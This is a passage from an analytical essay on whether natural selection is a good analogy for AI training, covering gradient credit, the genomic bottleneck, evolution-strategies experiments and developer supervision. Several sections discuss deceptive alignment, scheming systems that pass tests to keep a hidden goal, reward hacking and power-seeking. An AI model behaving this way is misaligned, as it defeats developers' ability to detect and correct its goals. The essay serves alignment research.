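Sourbut replied that practical versions of gradient descent also rescale their steps in various ways, and that speciation has little to do with how people train AI. These replies are good if the comparison only requires that both processes climb towards higher scores. They are weaker if it matters which of several equally good solutions a process reaches, since noise and step size can affect that. This matters for the evolution argument, which is about which goal a system learns when several would score equally well in training.

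Gradient descent can also be less precise than the four-parameter example suggests. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often score only its complete answers. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Backpropagation still gives every parameter its own slope. But if an answer reaches the right result despite a mistake, the method reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the answer, much as the mutant passed on its two harmful genes.

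### Whether finer credit reaches the goal

Optimists about alignment argue that gradient descent is precise enough to reshape an AI system's motives directly, whereas natural selection could shape human motives only crudely and indirectly. If developers notice an AI system lying to its users, they can add training examples in which honest answers score higher, and gradient descent will adjust all the parameters that contributed to the lies. Someone breeding animals for honesty would have to wait many generations for suitable mutations, which might also do harm elsewhere in the brain.

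The formula by Hubinger and colleagues, in which training scores only behaviour and not the goal behind it, gives a reason for doubt. Backpropagation doesn't change what training scores. By the chain rule, the slope for any parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\pi$ is the behaviour in training. A parameter that helps to represent a goal gets credit or blame only for its effect on that behaviour. If the behaviour already earns the best possible score, the first factor is zero and gradient descent leaves the goal alone, whatever it is.

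The maze with red doors shows how an agent can learn mostly the wrong goal even when backpropagation computes every slope correctly. Suppose the agent's attraction to an object is $p$ if the object is a door, plus $q$ if it is red. In training every door is red, so the attraction to a door is $p+q$. Suppose also that the agent scores best when this sum equals 1, and let the error be $\tfrac12(1-p-q)^2$. The slopes for $p$ and $q$ are then always identical, so training changes both by the same amount. If $p$ starts at 0 and $q$ at 0.6, both rise by 0.2 and training stops with $p$ at 0.2 and $q$ at 0.8. In a new maze, the agent's attraction is 0.2 to a blue door and 0.8 to a red chair, so it heads for the chair.

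But the optimist can change the training data. If the maze contains a blue door, the agent's attraction to it is 0.8 too low, and only $p$ has a nonzero slope. If the maze contains a red chair that the agent should ignore, the agent's attraction to it is 0.8 too high, and only $q$ has a nonzero slope. With these examples in training, gradient descent will correct both numbers, much faster than selection could. Precise credit is therefore an advantage whenever a wrong goal leads to behaviour that scores badly in training, but it can't help when the wrong goal and the right one score the same.

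The same distinction applies to humans. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, so even evolution with perfect information about every gene might have left people wanting sex.

Another complication is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Because it cleans well, it scores well, and training creates no pressure to correct the goal. Training may even preserve the mistake, since a robot that knew the dirt still existed would stop cleaning. So when gradient descent improves an AI system's behaviour, it may have changed either a motive or a belief about how to satisfy the same motive.

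Developers could avoid the problem by scoring the network's internals as well as its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training already does this coarsely, for example by penalizing large parameters. To score goals this way, developers would need to recognize a goal from the parameters.

### Why a proxy goal can come first

The agent in the maze started with a bias toward red. One reason to expect this, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that parts useful only in combination tend to develop late.

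This bias remains even when every parameter has its own slope, and it is visible in the slopes themselves. Suppose that recognizing a door takes two parts working together, one for frames and one for handles, while recognizing red takes only one. The product $uv$ then replaces $p$, and the attraction to a red door is $uv+q$. The slope for $u$ is $-v$ times the shortfall, and the slope for $v$ is $-u$ times the shortfall. If $u$ and $v$ start at 0.01 and $q$ starts at 0, both slopes are at first a hundred times smaller than the slope for $q$. As $q$ grows, it also reduces the shortfall, which makes the slopes for $u$ and $v$ smaller than they would otherwise be. With a learning rate of 0.1, training ends with $u$ and $v$ still below 0.03, and the preference for red accounts for more than 99.9% of the agent's attraction to red doors.

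Selection, like gradient descent, has difficulty developing two parts that depend on each other, because a mutation that improves one does little good while the other is missing. Selection may do slightly better, because an occasional large mutation can change both parts at once, whereas gradient descent relies on the slope at the current point.

The bias need not be permanent. If developers then train the agent on blue doors, where red doesn't help, $u$ and $v$ grow slowly at first and then quickly, and the agent's attraction to blue doors passes 0.8 after about 45 steps. This fits the order that Hubinger and colleagues expect, though their argument assumes that the network's calculations divide neatly into parts.

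It is probably weaker for today's language models than for an agent that starts from nothing. A language model learns a great deal about honesty and helpfulness from text before developers reward it for either, so it already has many of the supporting parts. But it has also learned what pleases people, which is an obvious proxy for being helpful.

### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained the same language models with both evolution strategies and gradient-based reinforcement learning. These experiments change the method of credit assignment while keeping the task the same, which comparisons between humans and AI can't do.

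Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At each step they made thirty noisy copies of a model, scored the copies' answers and used the scores to update all of the model's parameters. They used the same settings for every model, but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. Evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same program for evolution strategies on two small models and four sets of problems. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Hoy and colleagues used a newer model, and evolution strategies did better on all four of their tasks when run for 300 steps.

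The table gives some of the results on Countdown. For Qiu and colleagues, the last column shows the best of the five versions of reinforcement learning they tried.

| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | Gradient-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 31.0% |
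| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO scored more than twice as high in one as in the other. Which method does better there seems to depend on how well the researchers set up the reinforcement learning. GRPO's scores also vary within Qiu and colleagues' study. On their smallest model, one implementation reached 0.5% and another reached 13.0%, close to the 14.4% from evolution strategies. A method without backpropagation can therefore match one that uses it, though these scores don't establish that either is generally better.

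Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters roughly 100 times as far as GRPO did, and in an almost unrelated direction. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters nearly untouched, compared with less than 4% for evolution strategies. Yet models on the straight line between the two results performed about as well as the two results themselves, which suggests that most of the extra movement was harmless drift.

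After training on four tasks in a row, the model trained by evolution strategies had lost 3.7 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained by evolution strategies dropped about 10% on a test of common sense, and that its score kept falling after it had stopped improving at Countdown. This supports a modest version of the optimist's claim, that gradient descent can change what a task requires and leave more of the rest alone. But it would also leave alone a bad disposition that doesn't affect the score.

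Qiu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that its developers didn't intend. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model only for how close its answers were in length to the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty and reached similar rewards, but never produced these strings in four runs at each of two settings.

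One would expect the opposite if finer credit assignment always kept a system closer to its developers' intentions. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies optimize the average reward of many similar models, so a trick that works only for one exact set of parameters scores badly. They didn't test this explanation separately, and they say the mechanisms behind the differences between the methods still need to be characterized. The result comes from one model and one very simple reward, and neither Hoy and colleagues nor Abdi and colleagues tested for reward hacking.

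Reward hacking is also a different problem from a mismatched goal. The meaningless symbols scored well on the training objective, so the objective was at fault. The evolution argument concerns systems that score well in training and then pursue something else. None of these experiments tested for that, because they measured accuracy, answer length and changes in the model, which could all be the same whichever goal the model had. They also started from models that gradient descent had already trained on large amounts of text, so any goals or concepts from that stage were common to both methods. A more direct test would use both methods to train copies of a model on a task where two goals earn the same score, as in the maze with red doors, and then test the copies where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

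## The genome as a narrow channel

Evolution strategies find improvements differently from gradient descent, but both set a network's parameters directly. Natural selection has to work through a genome, which holds far less information than a full description of the brain that grows from it. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck, and Hubinger and colleagues call it an information funnel.

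Writers on AI risk agree that gradient descent doesn't have to work through a narrow channel like the genome, but they have drawn nearly opposite lessons from this. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used the genome's limit to help explain why humans don't care about spreading their genes, which suggests that AI systems may be easier to align than humans were. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares used it to help explain why many humans are sincerely kind and honest, which suggests that AI systems may not turn out kind and honest.

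### 750 megabytes for a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on differences between individual brains, compares this to the capacity of an old compact disc. This is an upper limit on the information available for building a brain, because much of the genome is repetitive and the rest of the body needs instructions too.

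Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how much space a complete list of the brain's connections would take. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections in all. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so the list would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

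That is about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a lower estimate of $10^{14}$ bits, which allows only one bit per connection, but the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

Some animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so recording whether each possible pair is connected would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. A mammal's genome is too small for such a list, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Real rules are more complicated and often depend on chemical markers on the surfaces of cells.

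The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which is more than 1,000 times the size of the human genome but still much less than Zador's estimate for the brain's wiring. Gradient descent can directly change all 810 gigabytes, whereas selection can directly change only the genome's 750 megabytes and has to leave the rest to growth and learning.

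The comparison with the genome isn't quite like for like, because Llama's parameters include what a person would learn in a lifetime, such as the capital of Peru, as well as anything resembling instinct. Zador similarly says that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and an animal's own learning. The 810 gigabytes also measure storage rather than how much the model has learned, and engineers can often remove most of a network's parameters with little loss of performance. The gap is so large that these corrections probably don't close it, but "1,000 times as much" doesn't measure how much more knowledge Llama contains than a newborn.

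### Experiments with a small "genome" network

Zador thinks the bottleneck may have been useful. Many animals are capable almost from birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. The instructions for all of this have to fit in the genome, and Zador suggests that its limited capacity favours general wiring rules over ones that suit only a few situations.

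Zador's reasoning comes from a familiar problem in statistics. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 will probably guess that 10 comes next, but a flexible enough formula can fit the same four numbers and predict 42. Allowing only simple formulas rules out 42. Statisticians call such a restriction a regularizer. He adds that genome size isn't fixed. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a human's, so our ancestors could presumably have had a larger one if it had been worth having.

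Zador later helped to test the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which used a small neural network as the genome of a larger one. The small network takes labels for two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole larger network.

The researchers first trained the large network on its task for a while. They then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as it could, and used it to generate a new large network. After hundreds of these rounds, they tested a newly generated network before training it, using its performance as a stand-in for an animal's abilities at birth.

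| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Accuracy when generated | Accuracy of ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task. A generated network still played the video game BeamRider very well at about 3,500-fold compression. These compression ratios are far below the brain's, though Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of the small network grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons in the large one.

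The evidence that compression produces more general abilities is mixed. A generated network for reading digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. Results were better for networks that moved from photographs to house numbers. With only the first layer carried over, a compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the new data, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed copy. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

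The most relevant result for AI risk comes from a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for running forward quickly. After ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in strange ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, that earned about as much as running. With networks generated at 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally. These networks also adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, because the uncompressed ones first had to unlearn their strange movements. So a narrow channel can affect which of several high-scoring solutions a system reaches. But this was one task with a small network, and the cheetah had nothing people would call a motive.

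Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a similar effect in networks built from repeated modules. One task was to say whether the recent part of a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. They either trained the connections between modules directly or trained a small network to generate them. They could reconstruct the generated connections to 90% accuracy from two to six basic patterns, but needed more than 25 for the directly trained ones. Networks with generated connections also withstood random damage better when the modules were small, but some took much longer to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

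In both studies the researchers trained the small network by gradient descent rather than by evolution. That makes the studies poor models of evolution, and Shuvaev and colleagues admit that feeding a trained network's connections back into its genome is biologically unrealistic. But using gradient descent is an advantage here, because it separates the effect of a narrow channel from the effect of selecting whole organisms. At least in these small networks, the channel alone made a difference.

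### Why a funnel favours planning

In one of their two passages on the genome as a narrow channel, Hubinger and colleagues argue that this narrowness may have helped produce mesa-optimizers, because a search procedure can be a compressed form of the behaviour it leads to.

They give the example of a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that can search any maze takes 400 bits, it is the shorter solution, even if training never includes a second maze. For a maze with 100 junctions, the list would be shorter. A brain has to make a great many decisions, and a small genome has no room to list the correct ones.

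*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), a theoretical paper, makes the related prediction that the tighter the genomic limit on a species, the more its members should depend on learning after birth. But learning isn't the same as planning towards a goal, and Zador's examples show how much unlearned behaviour the genome can encode despite this limit.

Deep learning has no narrow channel like the genome, which on its own makes mesa-optimizers less likely in AI than the human example suggests. But Hubinger and colleagues list other pressures towards short solutions. Developers may penalize large parameters or make different parts of a network share parameters, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions even when nobody penalizes complicated ones. A narrow channel might also reappear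 if developers train one system to design networks for many problems, because that system would have to find a single procedure that works for all of them.

Planning doesn't seem to require a narrow channel like the genome. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says the language models of 2024 had some ability to imagine and plan, perhaps comparable to that of a beaver building a dam, and gradient descent trained those models without a genome. So this part of the concession does little to weaken the case for AI risk.

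### The missing concept of a gene

The other passage is about which goal a planner ends up with, and it contains a more serious concession. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a goal matching the training objective will often take longer to describe than a proxy goal, because there are many possible proxies and some are likely to be simple. They then explain why this difference was especially large for humans.

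Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a genome could make them care about these things by attaching a few simple reactions to signals the brain already received. But they couldn't tell from what they saw or felt that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. To make them care about fitness, the genome would have had to build in a model of DNA and of the many things that help or hinder reproduction. All of this information would have had to pass through the genome's narrow channel, because early humans couldn't have learned any of it from experience.

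Carlsmith makes the same point more briefly when he explains why proxy goals may be easier to learn. Humans didn't have the concept of a gene until very recently, so it would have been much harder to evolve people who wanted to pass on their genes than people who wanted sex and power. He adds in brackets that "starting with cognitively sophisticated agents might help in this respect". He says in a footnote that he believes he heard the point from Evan Hubinger on a podcast, so the two works probably aren't independent support for it.

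Even if a creature learned about genes, evolution would have difficulty connecting a reaction to that concept. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a genome can easily connect a reaction to the cells of the retina because their location is predictable. It could build a crude detector for cute faces this way. But a learned concept, such as "this person has higher status than I do", has no predictable location. The essay concludes that the genome probably specifies fairly simple machinery and that human values develop through learning.

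Gradient descent doesn't have this difficulty, because it calculates a slope for every parameter, wherever a concept is stored. A language model has also learned about honesty from text before its developers start to reward honesty. To value honesty, the model only needs a link to something it already knows, whereas an early human would have needed an inborn theory of heredity to want to spread genes.

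By a rough calculation, picking out one concept in a model that has a million takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Building the concept of honesty from nothing might take millions of bits. So the human case is poor evidence that simplicity will push a language model away from the goal its developers intend, at least when that goal corresponds to a concept in its training data.

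This helps only to a limited extent, because the calculation also assigns 20 bits to "say what people like to hear." Concepts that take few bits to specify make both the intended goal and competing goals available, but they don't determine which one training will select. Some concepts are presumably easier for real networks to use than others, and nobody has a good way to measure this for goals.

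### Understanding a goal without adopting it

People worried about AI risk usually reply that a system can fully understand a goal without sharing it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that an AI system doesn't have to become drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. Carlsmith imagines sophisticated agents trained to get bananas in a world full of people. They might understand what people mean by good behaviour better than people do, and behave well whenever someone rewards them with bananas, but still care only about bananas.

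Humans seem to support this reply. People have known about genes for over a century, and learning about inclusive fitness doesn't usually make anyone want to maximize it. But natural selection has had only a few generations since then to favour people who care about spreading their genes, whereas developers keep training a language model after it has learned what honesty is. The human case therefore shows that knowledge doesn't turn into motivation by itself, which few optimists would dispute, but not what happens when training continues to reward the behaviour that the knowledge describes.

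Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might then change the system's goal so that it "points to" its knowledge of the training objective, much as the link to honesty would. Training might instead produce deceptive alignment, in which the system behaves well in training only because that serves a different goal later. A robot whose goal is to collect dust might clean carefully while its developers are still adjusting it, so that they don't change that goal. They think either arrangement could be shorter than building the whole objective into the system's goal, because the system can look up the details when it needs them. So simplicity again doesn't distinguish the good outcome from the bad one.

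They expect deception to be the more likely of the two if the system cares about what happens after its parameters next change, knows that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expects the threat of modification to end. Once such a system understands the objective, it will already behave as training requires, so training will put little further pressure on its goal to change.

The argument assumes that an agent acquires the wrong goal before it understands the right one. This is reasonable for an agent that learns everything by trial and error. A language model, however, learns about honesty while it is still learning to predict text, when it may not yet have any lasting goal to protect. If so, the first rewards for honest answers could motivate it to be honest before it has any reason to deceive anyone. They could also motivate it to please people instead. Having the concept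 early makes the good outcome easier to reach than it was for humans, but the reply is right that it doesn't guarantee that outcome.

### Friendliness as a short solution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the other direction in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They say our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship that covered every occasion when betrayal was safe. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a "simple hack" that achieved nearly the same thing. Honesty developed in a similar way, because people had to look honest long before they were clever enough to work out when they could get away with lying.

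A neural network has room to store an enormous number of conversational patterns, such as admitting a mistake when the user is likely to notice it and keeping quiet otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, but think it is much weaker than evolution's.

One problem with giving the bottleneck much of the credit for human kindness is that other mammals share it. Zador reports that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal. Lions kill one another's cubs, and the instructions for building their brains have to fit through a similar channel, so a narrow channel is not enough to make a species kind.

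Simple solutions can also be unkind. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them instincts that follow a simple rule based on the exact share of genes they have in common with someone, and no warmth towards anybody else. On this account, the way human brains already worked when humans began to need allies favoured broader feelings.

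The same page offers an explanation of empathy that depends more on the similarity between human brains than on the size of the genome. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model because other people's brains were so similar. They imagined other people's pain with the same machinery that produced their own, which made them wince. An AI system doesn't begin with a humanlike brain, so it can't take this shortcut in the same way. If this explanation is right, it gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will develop human kindness the way people did, and that reason would remain even if developers had to specify their networks with a 750-megabyte genome.

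The order in which a language model learns is a better reason to expect insincerity than the number of patterns its network can store. A creature that can't reason would need a long guide to betrayal, but a good planner would need only one short instruction, to be friendly unless betrayal is to its advantage. A small genome therefore favours sincere friends over fakes mainly when planning is poor, as it presumably was when feelings of friendship evolved. Language models, by contrast, have read about every common kind of lie before their developers reward them for telling the truth. That knowledge could help a model to deceive, but it could also let training point the model towards honesty.

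The simulated cheetah experiment gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, since the compressed networks avoided tricks that the uncompressed ones found. But tumbling is very different from betrayal, and nobody has yet used a "genome" network to compare sincere with feigned cooperation.

### Whether both inferences can be true

Hubinger and colleagues describe the bottleneck as an obstacle to alignment, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as a source of honesty. This looks like a contradiction, but the formula that Shuvaev and colleagues use for their networks shows how both could be right. They look for a genome $G$ that minimizes

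$$J = E(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

where $E$ is the error of the network that the genome produces, $H$ is the length of the genome and $\gamma$ is the price of each extra bit. A narrow channel corresponds to a high price, and ordinary gradient descent to a low one.

Suppose there are two possible solutions. One takes 100 bits and has an error of 0.02, and the other takes 10,000 bits and has an error of 0.01. With a low total being better, the price decides between them:

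| Solution | Total at a price of 0.00001 per bit | Total at a price of 0.0000001 per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits, error 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 bits, error 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.011 |

The short solution wins when each extra bit carries a large penalty, and the long one wins when the penalty is small. For Hubinger and colleagues, the short solution is to want food and sex, and the long one is to want to spread one's genes. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the short solution is to be a real friend, and the long one is to seem like a friend and betray people whenever that is advantageous. The same invented numbers work for both examples.

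Real friendship is a proxy goal. It helped our ancestors reproduce, and people now pursue it in ways that somewhat reduce their fitness, for instance by spending their savings on a friend's medical bills. Someone who betrayed friends exactly when it increased the number of their descendants would be better aligned with natural selection, but a much worse person. Hubinger and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares each give an example in which the genome's narrow channel kept humans from following their training objective closely. In the first example this looks like a failure, while in the second people are glad of it.

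The two inferences are therefore compatible, but combining them doesn't simply raise or lower the estimate of risk. If training isn't tightly limited in how much information it can store in an AI system, the system can follow its training objective more closely than humans followed theirs. That would remove one cause of the human mismatch, which weakens the evolution argument's prediction that learned goals will drift from the objective. It would also weaken the hope that an AI system will turn out kind even though its training never required kindness.

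The error in the formula, however, measures only behaviour. A deceptively aligned system could have as low an error as an honest one, so a wide channel guarantees a close match to the objective in the system's behaviour during training, but not in its goals. And when extra bits carry almost no penalty, length is little help in predicting which of two equally successful systems training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares argue here that gradient descent casts a wider net, which amounts to saying that there are many more ways to seem honest than to be honest. That may be true, but training starts from a particular model and follows particular rewards, rather than picking at random from all the networks that would score well. If human raters can't tell an honest answer from a convincing one, a network with enough capacity can learn the difference and exploit it.

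## Supervision and deliberate choice of what to reward

AI developers try to find out what a model is coming to value, and they change what training rewards when they see a problem. Nobody monitored early humans' values in this way or changed the conditions for having children to correct them. Optimists often give this difference as a reason to expect AI training to go better than evolution did, although AI systems can fool human raters.

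The word "supervision" covers three separate advantages. Suppose a company is training an AI system to answer customers' emails. The first advantage is continuous scoring. The company scores every reply and adjusts the system's parameters after each batch, so a bad habit can start to lose points soon after it appears. The second is choice of criterion, which includes revising the criterion later. When the company notices that the system promises refunds it can't give, it changes the scoring rule to penalize false promises. The third is the search for failures, which AI researchers call adversarial training. Employees write angry emails to elicit false promises and train the system on the results.

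A developer can supervise a system's behavior, choose deliberately what to reward, or search for situations where the system fails, and can do any of these without the others. A company might score every reply by a foolish rule, or have a sensible rule and never test it on an angry customer. Natural selection did none of these for what people learned during their lives. Selection depended only on how well their genes spread, and nobody chose that criterion or looked for situations in which people's motives would stop serving it. A designer who wanted people to care about spreading their genes could have handed out contraceptives in the Stone Age. People who used them eagerly would have left fewer children, so selection against whatever made them eager would have started tens of thousands of years ago.

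### What the papers concede

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith answers the objection that humans want power only because evolution often favoured people who sought it. He replies that his case doesn't depend on that history, because power is useful for almost any goal. But he grants that a stronger version of the objection may be right. It may not be very hard to train AI systems not to seek power in unintended ways "if you're actively trying to do so (evolution wasn't)".

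Developers trying to prevent power-seeking would have to choose to penalize it and search for it in many situations. They wouldn't necessarily have to give the system the right goal, because a system with a wrong goal could still be fairly safe if it never considered plans that involve taking control. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but he suspects such systems are hard to make, because they would have to know that power would help them and still leave it out of their plans. Few people consider murder as a way to get what they want, which may seem similar, but he points out in a footnote that murder would rarely work anyway, so they lose little by ignoring it.

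In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains how developers could correct a wrong goal by searching for failures. Suppose a system is rewarded for collecting gold coins and comes to want as many as possible over all time, but its developers want it to care only about the current task. They can let it choose between a few coins now and many coins after the task is over, and penalize it if it waits.

Carlsmith says this is a reason for optimism only about goals that develop before a system has situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is in training and what training rewards. A system that has this understanding and wants coins over all time may take the few coins now, because passing the test lets it keep its goal and collect more coins later. Developers therefore have to find the wrong goal before the system knows enough to hide it.

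Carlsmith also discusses slack, how far a system can fall short of the best possible score before training changes it. A finance firm has little slack if it fires anyone whose profits slip, and plenty if its employees can drink martinis at lunch. Evolution seems to have left humans a lot of slack, since many people could have more children than they do. Carlsmith can imagine that much longer selection would produce creatures that actively pursue genetic fitness. Developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data, but this makes continuous scoring stricter without adding new kinds of test. For example, if every door in the maze is red, an agent that wants red things loses no points, however strict the scoring.

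Some arithmetic shows how much a deliberate search can add. If a system misbehaves in a share $p$ of situations of some kind, and developers test it in $n$ of them, the chance that they see the problem at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system misbehaves in one of every 10,000 ordinary situations, its developers have only about a 10% chance of catching it in 1,000 ordinary tests. If they can guess what causes the misbehavior and write tests in which it happens one time in 100, their chance rises to more than 99.99% in the same number of tests. But if the system recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them, more tests don't help.

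Ngo and colleagues put their concession in an endnote. Much of their argument assumes that developers train a system, stop, and then deploy it in situations unlike those in training. They concede that if training continued after deployment, it could adapt the system to the new situations. They give three reasons for assuming that it stops:

1. Stopping is common practice.
2. A simple analysis should show what can go wrong before it considers solutions, and continued training is a solution.
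3. Continued training doesn't get rid of new situations, because the world keeps changing, and so does the system's own behaviour.

Common practice can change, and a wish for simplicity isn't evidence about the size of the risk. The point about new situations is stronger, and Ngo and colleagues support it with an experiment that Rohin Shah and others published in 2022. An agent learned to chop down trees, which grow back only if some are left standing. It chopped down all of them before it had learned to leave any, even though it was in training the whole time. Continuous scoring would eventually have taught it to leave some, but by then there were no trees. The researchers therefore ask whether further training would correct a system before it does unacceptable harm or becomes hard to correct. The answer is probably yes for a system that writes rude emails, but much less clear for one whose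 first serious mistake can't be undone.

### Selective breeding as a rival analogy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He considers animal breeding a better analogy. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's. He describes the lesson from breeding as much more tentative than the one people draw from natural selection.

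An essay on LessWrong compares training AI to breeding dogs. People bred dogs for behaviour that suited humans, and compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay argues that it would be odd to call a friendly dog a failure because it doesn't try to maximize its number of puppies, and that we should likewise judge an AI system by how well it does what its developers selected for, not by whether it pursues reward in the abstract. But the essay also says that a superintelligent dog probably wouldn't be safe, because it might replace humans with owners who played with it more.

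A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a personal reply to Christiano's argument. The staff member argued that developers can select for the behaviour they observe while a system changes in ways they aren't watching. Tigers, for example, evolved to be bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. This makes them hard for deer to see but conspicuous to any animal with better colour vision. Breeders have the same problem even though they start with a familiar animal, as the breathing difficulties of pugs and bulldogs show. A neural network has far more room for surprises because its developers don't start with anything so familiar.

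A critic of this reply pointed out that developers, unlike breeders, can give a network billions of examples of what to do in particular situations. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English. On this view, the hard part is knowing which examples would lead a network to behave as intended in new situations. Both sides more or less agree on that, though the staff member thinks developers have barely begun to show they can choose such examples.

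Breeding is a good analogy for how developers choose what to reward, but it understates how continuously they can score a model, because a breeder has to wait for the next litter. It also leaves out the most worrying way for a search to fail, which is that the thing being selected understands the test and has a reason to pass it. Dogs don't know that a breeder is deciding which of them will have puppies.

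### Whether evolution had one criterion

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, disputes that evolution selected humans for fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that which traits it favours keeps changing. Soot, for example, changed which colour selection favoured in peppered moths. Selection can also lower average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade each other and use energy to grow wood, and they may produce less fruit than the original bushes.

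Sotala illustrates fitness with a moth breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which the pale variant makes up 60% of the copies of a colour gene. All 36 pale moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. In the next generation the pale variant makes up 67.5% of the copies. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

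He is optimistic about training AI because humans still want most of what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex, children and their children's safety. Even limiting family size isn't new, because foragers had smaller families than farmers, and people restricted births by harsher means long before modern contraception. Evolution's criteria were varied and kept changing, but developers can train an AI system on a single fixed one. He concludes that such a system should be even more reliable than humans have been.

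Sotala is right that fitness isn't a separate target that selection aims at, but his argument applies equally to systems that go wrong. The agents that kept collecting useless keys were also doing what training had favoured, since collecting keys had always led to rewards before. A system can keep every trait that training selected and still disappoint its developers if those traits served their purpose only in the training environment. AI developers also change the criterion by adding tasks, dropping tasks and adjusting penalties, sometimes in the middle of training. Unlike soot settling on trees, these changes are deliberate, but the finished system still reflects a mixture of criteria.

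### When the score is wrong

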